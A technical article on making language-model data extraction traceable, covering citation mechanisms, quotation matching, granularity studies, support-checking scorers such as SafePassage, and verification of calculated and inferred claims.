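Software can also let the model answer freely, then search the document for the passage. LangExtract, an open-source library by Google engineers, takes this approach. *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) explains that the library gives each extraction a character range and highlights it in the original text. According to *Alignment and Spans*, the documentation for a port of the library to another programming language, the software first tries to match all the extractions exactly and in order, which helps with repeated phrases. It then looks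 for partial matches for the rest, and finally for approximate ones.

If every search fails, the extraction has no character range, and the developer can filter it out. According to the project's *LangExtract* page, this can happen when the model copies from the examples in its prompt instead of from the document.

Searching the document for an extracted value works only if the value resembles the text. Kutiyanawala and colleagues list cases where it does not, such as a model returning "January 1, 2025" when the document reads "1/1/2025", or "Net 30" when it reads "payment within thirty (30) days of receipt of invoice". An inferred value, such as the tribunal's decision date, may have no match, so the software has to search for its evidence spans instead.

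An address in LangExtract can also appear to cover more than it does. The library can attach attributes to an extraction, and Goel and Kiraly call an attribute "inferred" if it comes from the model's knowledge of the world. Most labelling schemes use the word for conclusions drawn from the document. The project's example text mentions "Lady Juliet" without her family name, and the page suggests that a developer could add the attribute "Capulet family daughter". The character range for "Lady Juliet" would be correct, but the attribute would come from the model's knowledge and have no support in the text.

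### Right document, wrong passage

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared the three approaches directly. Their framework, FullCite, requires a document identifier and a verbatim snippet after every claim. They tested it in three versions:

- **Prompted:** the model receives instructions and writes both parts itself.
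- **Constrained:** software restricts the identifier and the snippet to what is in the supplied documents. If the model gets stuck, it starts again, up to three times.
- **Post hoc:** the model writes freely, and software replaces an inexact snippet with the most similar passage in the cited document.

The post hoc version measures similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It accepts a match at 0.7 or above. In one example, a source contained the phrase "culturally responsible learning environments", and the model replaced "responsible" with "responsive", which the source's author probably meant. The two sentences share 13 of 15 distinct words, a similarity of 0.87, so the software finds the right passage. The constrained version would have rejected the answer at "responsive" and started again.

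The same tolerance can hide an important difference, such as a wrong year. "Date of hearing: 17 January 2013" and the line in the tribunal's decision share five of the seven distinct words they contain between them, so the claim scores 0.71 and would also pass. The software would then show the correct line beside the incorrect claim, and the reader would have to notice the mismatch.

The tests used two small open models and three sets of questions. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and ExpertQA has questions from 32 fields. Each cell below gives the F1 score for citing the right documents, then the F1 score for citing the right snippets.

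| Version | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Qwen3-8B | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Prompted | Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Constrained | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Constrained | Gemma-3-12B | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |
| Post hoc | Qwen3-8B | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
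| Post hoc | Gemma-3-12B | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |

The document score is higher than the snippet score in all 18 cases. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because each question came with only a few documents (1.6 on average in ASQA) but many possible snippets. Even so, a correct document identifier is weak evidence that the snippet beside it is correct.

Post hoc matching gave the best snippet scores in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Gemma on BioASQ, where prompting alone did better. The gains on ASQA came with many refusals, because a model that fails every retry replies that it cannot answer from the documents. The refusal rate on ASQA was 41.7% with post hoc matching and 56.6% with the constraint, compared with 0.2% with prompting alone. If the scores leave out refused questions, they partly reflect an easier set of questions.

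Models also tended to cite documents near the start of the prompt. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, and 81.8% of the citations in the prompted version pointed to the first two. None of the three methods corrects this, because a citation to the first document is as valid in form as one to the fifth.

### Two commercial systems

According to LlamaIndex's *Metadata Extensions*, LlamaExtract, a commercial service for extracting data from documents, can return a page number, the matching text, one or more boxes and the page dimensions for every field. In the documentation's example, a phone number on page 1 has a box that starts at x = 177 and y = 82 on a page 612 units wide and 792 high. A viewer can therefore start the box 29% of the way across the page and 10% of the way down at any display size. In a list of facts, each fact gets its own citation.

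Citations are off by default in the service's API, and LlamaIndex warns that they slow extraction significantly. Versions up to 31 March 2026 could also return a short explanation for each field, but newer versions do not. A reader can still find the passage behind an inferred value, but has to work out the reasoning without an explanation.

Anthropic's citation feature divides PDFs and plain text into sentences before the model answers. The model can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones, and software converts each citation into the quoted text and its location. The location is a character range for plain text, a page range for PDFs and a block number for documents the developer has divided into blocks. Anthropic promises that citations will not point outside the supplied documents. It also reports higher precision and recall than with prompting alone in its own tests, but gives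 no figures.

Even when the citations from Anthropic's citation feature point to valid locations, some claims may have no citation. Developers who want one for each extracted value have to ask for one line per field and then check each line, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee that a line will contain a value or a citation. A prompt that asks only for structured data may produce few citations or none. The feature also can't cite images, so a scanned PDF without extractable text gets no citations.

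### How much text to cite

Developers also have to choose the granularity of citations, the size of the unit that each one points to. Many systems and benchmarks cite single sentences because sentences are quick to read. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether citing single sentences makes the citations worse.

They gave four open models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, complete documents divided into numbered chunks. Each chunk contained k consecutive sentences, where k was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The text was the same every time and only the divisions changed. The models answered 585 questions and cited chunks for their statements. A further model then judged the citations on three measures:

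- **Citation precision** is the share of cited chunks that contain information relevant to the statement.
- **Citation recall** is 1 if the cited chunks together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not.
- **Citation F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a sample of 200 statements, the judge gave the same citation F1 as human annotators 81% of the time.

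Larger chunks have an obvious advantage, because two chunks of eight sentences contain sixteen sentences and two single-sentence chunks contain only two. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of cited chunks by k to get the total number of sentences cited. They sorted the statements into bands by this total, such as 8 to 15 sentences, and compared chunk sizes only within a band. For Llama-3.3-70B, that band gave these results:

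| Sentences per chunk | Statements | Average sentences cited | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339 | 9.8 | 0.372 |
| 8 | 1,077 | 8.0 | 0.667 |

The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.176 to 0.547 and 0.466 to 0.881), but the pattern recurred. Citation F1 was generally lowest with chunks of one or two sentences. The best size was four or eight sentences in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and band, and 16 or 32 sentences in the other four. Chunk size had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

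Wang and colleagues offer several explanations. A sentence often depends on its neighbours. In their example, one sentence names Alberic III, but the sentences after it are needed to establish the family relationship in question. Citing only the first sentence gives incomplete evidence, while a chunk of several sentences includes the relationship too. Models also tend to find the right area without identifying the exact sentences, and a larger chunk is more likely to include them. With very large chunks, recall usually falls, perhaps because irrelevant text distracts the model.

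The way precision is calculated also favours larger chunks. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences that together fully support a claim, but only three of them are relevant. As eight separate chunks, they have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of 0.55. As one chunk, they score 1 on both. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not depend on how the text is divided, yet it also peaked below the largest chunk size in 15 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence against very large chunks, but it doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.372 to 0.667 comes from better citations and how much from the scoring.

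Comparisons within a band also involve different kinds of statement. With chunks of eight sentences, a statement in the band of 8 to 15 sentences must cite exactly one chunk, because two would make sixteen sentences. With single-sentence chunks, it must cite at least eight, which may happen mostly with difficult claims. Llama-3.3-70B cited only two or three sentences far more often (1,253 statements), and the gap for those statements was smaller, with an F1 of 0.506 for single sentences and 0.588 for pairs. The main analysis leaves out statements that cite just one sentence, because no larger chunk size could produce that total. It therefore excludes the case that supporters of short citations have in mind, where a statement cites a single well-chosen sentence.

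A person can surely check one such sentence more quickly than a paragraph. The advantage disappears when the model cites about nine scattered sentences and only 30% to 39% of them are relevant, as happened in the 8-to-15 band. Wang and colleagues did not measure checking time, but their impression from annotating the sample was that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, while with chunks of 16 or more they mainly had to find the relevant part.

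The best size also depends on the task. For Llama-3.3-70B in the band of 16 to 31 sentences, chunks of 16 worked best for summaries of government reports, where the evidence tends to come in long passages. Chunks of four worked best for questions that combine facts from different articles. When Wang and colleagues chose one size per dataset using half the questions, citation F1 on the other half was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences.

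A record can combine two sizes by storing the address of a paragraph and highlighting one sentence inside it. The reader starts with the highlighted sentence and can read the rest of the paragraph if a pronoun or a missing date makes the sentence unclear. If the model highlights the wrong sentence in the right paragraph, the reader can still see the evidence. Wang and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but they found that models often locate the right area and miss the exact sentences, which is a good argument for it.

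Citing a paragraph doesn't help when the evidence for a claim is in separate places, as it is for the tribunal's decision date. A chunk large enough to contain both passages would also include everything between them, so each passage needs its own address and highlighted sentence.

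## Checking an extracted claim against its passage

Before a reader compares a record with the document, software can check whether the quoted text exists in the document and whether it supports the claim. A record that names Ana Lindqvist as the judge and quotes section 1 of the tribunal's decision passes only the first check, because that section doesn't support the claim. If a model gives the correct hearing date and quotes "The hearing took place on 17 January 2012", the record passes only the second check, because the quotation supports the date but doesn't appear in the document.

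A text comparison is enough to check that a passage exists in the document, but checking that it supports the claim requires an entailment test. The methods below suit claims that the document states outright, and claims that need several steps of reasoning are harder to check. Neither check shows whether the model used the passage to produce its answer.

### Why exact matching is too strict

The simplest way to check that a quotation exists is to search the document for an exact match. This rejects many good quotations because models tidy up text as they copy it. In Barrow and colleagues' tests on Canadian refugee decisions, an exact search failed for 5% to 10% of the passages copied by even the best models. One decision contained "o ctober 2007", with a stray space from the scanning software, and the model wrote "October 2007". In another, the model changed "in chamb ers" to "in chambres",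 removing the stray space but putting the word into French. The models also changed capital letters and occasionally added or dropped whole phrases. About 5% of the extractions by o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a copying error, compared with 42% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

Formatting differences also cause exact matching to fail. *TenetBench* (2026) tests whether models' answers break professional codes of ethics, using a second model as a judge that must quote the offending part of an answer. An exact search found 62.3% of the judge's 1,343 quotations. Another 288 were in the answer but lacked its markdown symbols for headings and bold text, and 133 were shortened or reordered. Only 85 did not occur in the answer. Exact matching would therefore have reported about six times as many missing quotations as there were.

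The prompt probably also affects how often models quote exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) asked models for parents' concerns in the parents' own words but did not say that the quotations had to be exact. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations were verbatim, against 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) required exact wording when testing models on clinical guidelines, and 94.3% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched character for character. The instruction may explain only part of the difference, because the two studies differ in language and task and the first used only ten interviews.

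Language models have trouble copying long passages exactly, even when the prompt demands it. *When Copying Is Hard* describes two typical errors in copying from contracts, scientific papers and code. The model may replace a word in the middle with a plausible alternative, or it may keep copying after the requested passage has ended. Searching the document for the exact copied text catches the replaced word but not the overrun, because the extra text is in the document too. The study used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

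The software compares the quotation with a transcription of the page, and the transcription may have corrected errors in the original. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak et al., 2026) tested 15 systems on transcribing page images with deliberately misspelt words. Two traditional OCR programs never restored the original spelling of a scrambled word. Several vision-language models, which read images and generate text, did so often enough to matter. olmOCR-2, a model built for transcription, misread only 4.8% of scrambled English words, but in 58.6% of those errors it restored the original spelling. Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so the problem does not affect every vision model.

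If one of these models transcribed a scan of the tribunal's decision and changed "Lindqvist" to the more common "Lindquist", a second model would copy the wrong spelling and its quotation would match the transcript. A reader could find the error only by checking the page image.

### SafePassage, step by step

Barrow and colleagues designed SafePassage to accept passages with copying errors but reject invented text. They call a passage safe if it exists in the document and supports the extracted information. The pipeline has three steps.

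A language model returns each extracted value with a context, which is text copied from the document as evidence. The value can have a fixed format, such as separate fields for year, month and day, but the context should keep the document's wording. The prompt asks for a context of only the value and one or two neighbouring words.

**Alignment.** Software looks for the part of the document that best matches the context. It uses the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which dates from 1981 and originally compared molecular sequences. The algorithm lines up two strings and allows for characters that differ or are missing from one of them. If the best alignment is L characters long and M of those characters match, the score is

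s = M / L

In Barrow and colleagues' example, 31 characters match over an alignment of 35, so the score is 31/35 = 0.886. The pipeline keeps only extractions that score at least 0.6.

A scorer checks whether the passage entails the field name and value. It can be a small entailment model, which outputs a probability, or a language model, which outputs "supports" or "insufficient". Both use the document's own text from the alignment step as the premise, not the extraction model's copy of it.

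That last detail is important because a small copying error can reverse the meaning of a passage. Suppose section 3 of the tribunal's decision reads "The hearing was not held in private", and the model drops the "not" when copying the sentence. The original has 35 characters and the copy has 31, all of which match, so an alignment of the full sentence scores 0.886, the same as the harmless example above. A scorer given the model's copy would accept "private" as the type of hearing, but one given the document's sentence can reject that value because the sentence still contains the "not".

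An extracted value can also be false when its context is copied exactly from the document. In one example from the language-model scorer's prompt, the extracted value is "Judge: Joe Burrow" and the context is "the claimant joe burrow". If those words are in the document, the context passes alignment with a score of 1. It fails the support check because it identifies Burrow as the claimant, not the judge.

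In the alignment formula, L is the length of the part that aligns, which may be shorter than the context. If a model adds an invented phrase to a few real words, the alignment may therefore cover only the real words and score close to 1. Barrow and colleagues do not mention a minimum length, though one would be easy to add. The invented phrase does not reach the scorer, which receives only text from the document, but an interface that displayed the model's version of the context would show the phrase to readers.

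### Other ways to match, and what to do when matching fails

There is no standard measure or threshold for approximate matching. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) extracts rules from documents and compares each rule's source text with overlapping stretches of the original. It requires a character similarity above 0.85, which is stricter than SafePassage's 0.6, although the two scores are calculated differently. The sentence with the missing "not" might pass either test.

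*EvidenT* (2026), a design for company assistants, counts how many of a quotation's five-word sequences also occur in the cited document. A small change can lower this overlap sharply. A twelve-word quotation contains eight such sequences, and changing one word near the middle breaks five of them, so the overlap falls to 3/8 whether the change corrects an OCR error or alters a fact.

The choice of threshold affects the reported error rate, but the kind of text can affect it more. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) counted an extraction as hallucinated if its evidence was not similar enough to the text of the source paper. The rate was 7.7% with a similarity threshold of 80% and 6.1% with a threshold of 70%. Excluding evidence from tables and figures lowered the rates to 1.4% and 0.6%. Some of the failures may be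 invented evidence, but others may occur because PDF-to-text software often rearranges tables. A similarity score can't distinguish between these causes.

Systems also differ in how they handle a quotation that fails the check. *Beyond Similarity* discards the rule. *EvidenT* treats a complete lack of overlap as a sign that the model may have cited the wrong document, and replaces the address if it finds the passage elsewhere. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which compares new research papers with earlier work, keeps the comparison but weakens the conclusion. If the model's verdict is that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, but the software can't verify the supporting quotation, the verdict changes to "cannot refute". This seems a sensible default when a wrong accusation would do serious harm, because the failed quotation leaves the question open.

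### The test on refugee decisions

Barrow and colleagues tested the scoring step by having nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta extract dates, places, organizations, judges and types of hearing from 1,000 Canadian refugee decisions. People then judged 1,500 of the extractions, and the researchers used up to 500 of these judgements to train scorers.

In the results below, precision is the share of flagged extractions that were hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the scorer flagged. DeBERTaV3 is a small model already trained for entailment, and HHEM 2.1 is a ready-made hallucination detector.

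| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 without further training | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTaV3 trained on language-model labels | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| DeBERTaV3 trained on human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTaV3 trained on language-model labels, then human labels | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

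The two ready-made models missed more than three quarters of the hallucinations. A likely reason is that entailment models usually learn from complete sentences, while these pairs are fragments. To infer "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17" from "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012", the model has to treat a field name as a statement and match the same date in two formats.

Training the small model on the task fixed most of this. The training data included about 40,000 labels from GPT-4.1 and 500 from people, who took about two hours to produce them. With both sets of labels, the small model found more hallucinations than GPT-4.1 and raised fewer false alarms. It already outperformed GPT-4.1 with 200 human labels. Barrow and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 extractions costs about $2 with GPT-4.1 and less than a tenth of a cent with the small model.

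However, the trained scorers had an advantage because they learned from the same types of fields and documents used in the test. A scorer trained on hearing dates in refugee decisions may do much worse on payment terms in contracts. Barrow and colleagues list scorers that generalize across tasks as future work.

### What the scores mean for 1,000 fields

Suppose a model fills in 1,000 fields, 80 of them with hallucinated values, and the best scorer checks them all. With a recall of 0.857, it catches about 69 of the 80 and misses 11. With a precision of 0.928, it also wrongly flags about 5 others. A reviewer who looks only at the flagged fields checks about 74. The other 926 still contain the 11 missed hallucinations, so the error rate among the accepted fields is about 1.2%, down from 8%.

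These figures would change with another extraction model or another set of documents. Recall describes only how the scorer handles hallucinated fields, so it can stay the same when such fields become rarer. Precision also depends on how many sound fields there are to flag by mistake. In the example, the scorer wrongly flags 5.3 of the 920 sound fields before rounding, or 0.58%. If that rate and the recall stay constant, the results are:

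| Hallucinated fields per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Sound fields flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 69 | 11 | 5 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 171 | 29 | 5 | 0.97 |

A better extraction model therefore makes the same scorer look less precise. With 20 hallucinated fields, one flag in four is a false alarm.

The calculation also assumes that about 8% of the extractions in Barrow and colleagues' test were hallucinated, but they do not report the actual share. About 5% of o4-mini's extractions lacked adequate evidence, and o4-mini was the best of the nine models, so the share across all nine was presumably higher. If it was 20%, a precision of 0.928 implies that the scorer wrongly flagged 1.7% of the sound fields. At that rate, 920 sound fields would produce about 15 false alarms instead of 5, and precision would fall to 0.82.

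A flagged value may be correct but have too little context to show which date it gives. Since SafePassage requires only one or two neighbouring words, some of its flags may need a longer quotation rather than a different value.

### A 99.1% match rate

Many projects report only whether their quotations appear in the source. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to analyse 4,322 responses to the European Commission's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act. The model assigned 15,368 topics to passages in the responses and supported them with 20,951 quotations. The prompt required exact copies, and when the researchers compared each quotation with its source paragraph, 99.1% matched.

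The 99.1% match rate is good evidence that the model rarely invented quotations. About 190 quotations did not match, and Bertaglia and colleagues regard these as possible hallucinations. The rate combines exact and approximate matches, and they report neither the split nor the matching threshold, so the share of verbatim quotations may be lower.

The match rate doesn't show whether the quotations support the topics. If a citizen praised a shopping app for its clear design, and the model filed the comment under dark patterns (designs that manipulate users), the quotation would still match. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work. The rate also doesn't cover concerns that the model overlooked. The model returned no topic for 33.6% of the passages it received, and the software withheld other passages because they looked like noise. Many of the withheld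 passages were probably headers and signatures, as intended, but the researchers warn that their filter works poorly on tables and on short statements with real content.

Scanning errors can also go unnoticed. Bertaglia and colleagues found that OCR sometimes reads across the columns of a page instead of down them. A quotation from the resulting text would match the stored version, even though no such sentence appears in the PDF.

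Many answers can be wrong even when all their quotations match the source. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, four language models answered questions about people from their public records. Among the answers whose quotations were all verbatim, only 49% to 73% were correct, depending on the model. Those questions often require inference, so extracting a simple field such as a hearing date should be more accurate.

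### Exact quotations with missing evidence

Zhang and colleagues measured existence and support separately. They gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. The models had to follow every clinical claim with a verbatim quotation. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for marked omissions. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the quotations supported the whole claim, part of it or none of it. The results for six of the fourteen models show how far the two measures can diverge:

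| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims the quotations fully support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Five of these models made few copying errors, but their share of fully supported claims ranged from a third to more than three quarters. Most of the other claims were partly supported. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. Of the model's 401 incompletely supported claims, 347 had additions like this, and another 40 were stronger than the guideline, for example replacing "should" with "must".

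Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had read. When Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search those sections for further quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The original score was therefore low much more because the model quoted too little than because it invented claims. Incomplete quotations still matter to a clinician, who can't confirm the twelfth week from the quotation and has to open the guideline.

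Longer claims were fully supported less often, since each additional detail needs evidence. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of its claims under 25 words and 28% of those with 35 words or more. Length alone does not explain these results, because GPT-5.4 did better in every length group. A revised prompt telling the models to support every point improved results for most of them but did not close the gap.

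The judge's verdicts seem reliable enough for these comparisons. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 cases without seeing the verdicts, and they agreed with the judge (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) about as much as they agreed with each other (0.85). But small differences between models mean little, since Claude Opus 5 scored about 43% in two repeat runs, compared with 37% originally.

A form field contains one value and leaves less room for unsupported details than a sentence does. For summaries and answers, the results are a good reason to split sentences into single claims before checking them, or at least to let the checker return "partly supported". SafePassage's language-model scorer has only the labels "supports" and "insufficient", so it can't distinguish a claim with one unsupported detail from a claim with no support.

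### Support checkers in other domains

Another approach is to check the names and numbers in an answer one by one. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares each of them with the retrieved text by wording, meaning and numerical value. The numerical score is the count of numbers that the two texts share divided by the count of distinct numbers across the two texts. Suppose a model returns "17 January 2013" and the document has "17 January 2012". If the software extracts the day and the year, the texts share one number (17) out of three (17, 2012 and 2013), for a score of 0.33. That is a much clearer sign of an error than the word overlap of 0.71 in the previous section, where the same error went undetected.

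Shared words can also make a passage seem to support a claim when it doesn't. Jia and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison after small changes, such as removing punctuation or leaving out the strongest piece of evidence. If the support score drops sharply, they treat the match as fragile. This is reasonable for facts that appear several times, but it could penalize a fact that a document gives only once, such as a hearing date. The judge's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) address a related problem, passages about something else with the same name. For example, a passage about the planet Mercury can neither support nor refute a claim about the metal.

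General-purpose support checkers are still far less accurate than the best scorer in the refugee study. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark tests them on 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries and answers to experts' questions. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.5% for their company's system, which combines three models. That matched the best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026.

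Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, a model checking the 1,000 fields above would catch 54 hallucinations, miss 26 and flag about 101 sound fields, so roughly two in three flags would be false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because checking a sentence from a summary against a whole document is harder than checking a date against one line. But it shows how quickly false alarms accumulate when most claims are sound.

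A system can reduce false alarms by missing more unsupported claims, or do the reverse. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two of its models agree. On a sample of the benchmark, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson defend this choice by arguing that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. For a court date or a drug dose, a missed error may do more harm than an unnecessary check, in which case the strictest model would be the better choice.

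Accuracy also varies widely around this average, depending on the kind of text. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 90.6% on one dataset but 60.0%, not far above guessing, on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. A team with a new type of document can't know in advance which result to expect, so it needs to label a sample of its own extractions first. Labeling 250 of them would take about an hour at the pace of Barrow and colleagues' annotators.

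## Checking an inferred claim: premises, steps and explanations

A support check compares a claim with a passage, but often no single passage supports an inferred claim. For example, the tribunal's decision date, 26 February 2012, follows only from sections 2 and 5 together.

Even two correct quotations don't settle the claim, because the reviewer also has to know how the model combined them and what it took for granted. Written out in full, the inference has five parts:

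| Part | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | The hearing took place on 17 January 2012 | section 2 |
| Premise 2 | The tribunal issued its decision 40 days after the hearing | section 5 |
| Assumption 1 | Both sections refer to the same hearing | not stated |
| Assumption 2 | The 40 days are calendar days | not stated |
| Operation | 17 January 2012 + 40 days = 26 February 2012 | both premises and both assumptions |

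The explanation in the original record covered only the last row. "40 days" ordinarily means calendar days, but 26 February 2012 was a Sunday, an unusual day for a tribunal to issue a decision. If the tribunal counts working days, the date is Tuesday 13 March, or later if there were public holidays. The quotations and the arithmetic are correct either way. A reviewer who can see the assumption knows to look up the tribunal's rule for counting days, which isn't in the document.

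### What a program can recompute

In *VisProve*, the label "inference" covers comparison, calculation, ordering, conditional reasoning and the integration of evidence. These operations need different checks. The table below sorts inferences by how much of the check a program can do.

| Kind of inference | Example | What a program can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | adding 40 days to the hearing date | repeat the calculation | whether the numbers and the formula are the right ones |
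| Combining passages | taking "the hearing" in section 5 to be the one in section 2 | confirm that both passages exist and compare names and dates | whether they concern the same event |
| Classifying under a definition | calling the decision prompt under a rule that allows 60 days | compare 40 with 60 | whether the rule applies to this case |
| Interpreting silence | concluding that no interpreter attended because the decision mentions none | search every page for an interpreter | whether the decision would have mentioned one |

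One claim can involve several kinds. The decision date needs two passages and a sum, and a program can fully check only the sum.

### Right formula, wrong number

Calculated values can be nearly as accurate as copied ones when the formulas are known in advance. Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Papers to Property Tables*, used Gemini 3 Pro to collect data from 30 papers on how metals break under shock. The model copied each value from the text or tables if it could, otherwise calculated it with a prescribed formula, and read it off a graph only as a last resort. Accuracy was 94.93% for copied values, 92.04% for calculated ones and 83.49% for those read from graphs.

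The evidence log for a calculated value contains the formula and its inputs. For the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression, one entry gives B = ρ₀ × c², with a density of 10,472 kg/m³ and a sound speed of 3,140 m/s. A reader can redo the calculation and get 103 gigapascals. The formula came from the prompt, not the paper, so the record should identify it as an outside premise.

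A correct formula still gives a wrong result if an input is wrong. In one paper, the model read a velocity of 48 m/s from a graph when the table gave 54 m/s, so the stress it calculated was about 10% too low. Such errors may explain most of the gap in accuracy between direct and calculated values. If each input were as reliable as a direct value and errors were independent, a formula with two inputs would give the right answer only 90% of the time, even with perfect arithmetic.

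The choice of input can also be debatable. Rameshbabu and colleagues ran the same prompt with Claude Opus 4.5, and for one paper the two models chose different velocities from the same table. The paper reported a lower and an upper value. Either was defensible, and redoing the calculation could not show which one the database needed.

Software can do the calculation instead of the model. *LAVA*, by Shu, Wang and colleagues, describes a 2025 system for checking payslips, tax forms and other financial documents. The model writes a formula such as "100 + 200 + 300" and copies the total stated in the document, and a program such as a Python interpreter evaluates the formula. A second model then checks whether the formula fits the rule. If it doesn't, the system requests a new formula, up to twice.

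The researchers tested the system on about 1,000 documents from Canadian mortgage applications, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without the calculation step, the share of wrong answers rose from 7% to 56% for arithmetic with extra conditions, such as rounding, and from 5% to 10% for simpler sums. It barely changed for multi-step logic (28% to 29%). Removing the step also removed the second model's check, so the loss of the calculator may not explain the whole increase.

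Shu and colleagues use one payslip to illustrate three errors. The payslip gives total deductions as 7,633.44, but the five deductions add up to 7,733.44, so the system should report a mismatch.

- **Wrong sum:** the model copies all five deductions correctly but gives their sum as 7,633.44. Recalculation finds this error.
- **Invented number:** the model changes one deduction from 660.50 to 560.50, and the sum now matches the stated total. Recalculation confirms the false result, but a search of the payslip for each number would expose it.
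- **Wrong operation:** when checking gross pay, the model adds a subtotal as if it were another item of pay and adds an adjustment that it should subtract. The amounts are on the payslip and the sum is correct, so finding the error requires an understanding of the table.

A record of a calculation needs a source location for every number in the formula, including the number's sign and row label.

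### Linking facts across a paper

A claim that combines passages is harder to check, because the facts can all be correct while the link between them is wrong. Meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, depends on such links. For each result, a researcher needs to know which variable predicts which, by what statistical method, under what conditions and how strongly. These details are often in different parts of a paper.

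Tan and D'Souza (February 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five disciplines in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*. The easiest queries required one field, such as the sample size. Harder ones required linked fields, such as each population with its sample size. Derived queries required a value calculated from the extracted fields, such as the average sample size.

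Tan, D'Souza and Auer repeated the test in November with GPT-5.4, Gemma 4, MiniMax-M2.5 and two Qwen3.5 models (*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, 2026). In the table, "study" covers populations, places and sample sizes, while "analysis" covers variables, methods and results. Extraction scores are F1 out of 100, and derived answers had to be exact.

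| Query | GPT-5.2, February | Qwen3-VL, February | Average of five models, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field, study | 50 | 62 | 65.5 |
| Linked fields, study | 20 | 30 | 42.7 |
| Derived value, study | 27 | 33 | 39.0 |
| One field, analysis | 45 | 45 | 64.0 |
| Linked fields, analysis | 22 | 22 | 42.5 |
| Derived value, analysis | 19 | 28 | 2.3 |

The February figures come from runs on one paper at a time, while the November averages also include runs with all of a field's papers in one prompt. The derived queries about analyses also became harder. In February, most of them required counting items within each paper, but in November they covered all the papers in a field. The scoring changed too, so the columns do not measure progress between the two studies. One person wrote the reference answers for both.

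In both studies, scores fell sharply when the models had to link fields. For study details, part of the fall came from wording. When Tan and colleagues also accepted answers with less detail than the reference, the score for linked study fields rose from 42.7 to 71.3, 7 points below the score for single fields. For analyses, a gap of about 20 points remained under the same lenient scoring, so those errors were mostly real.

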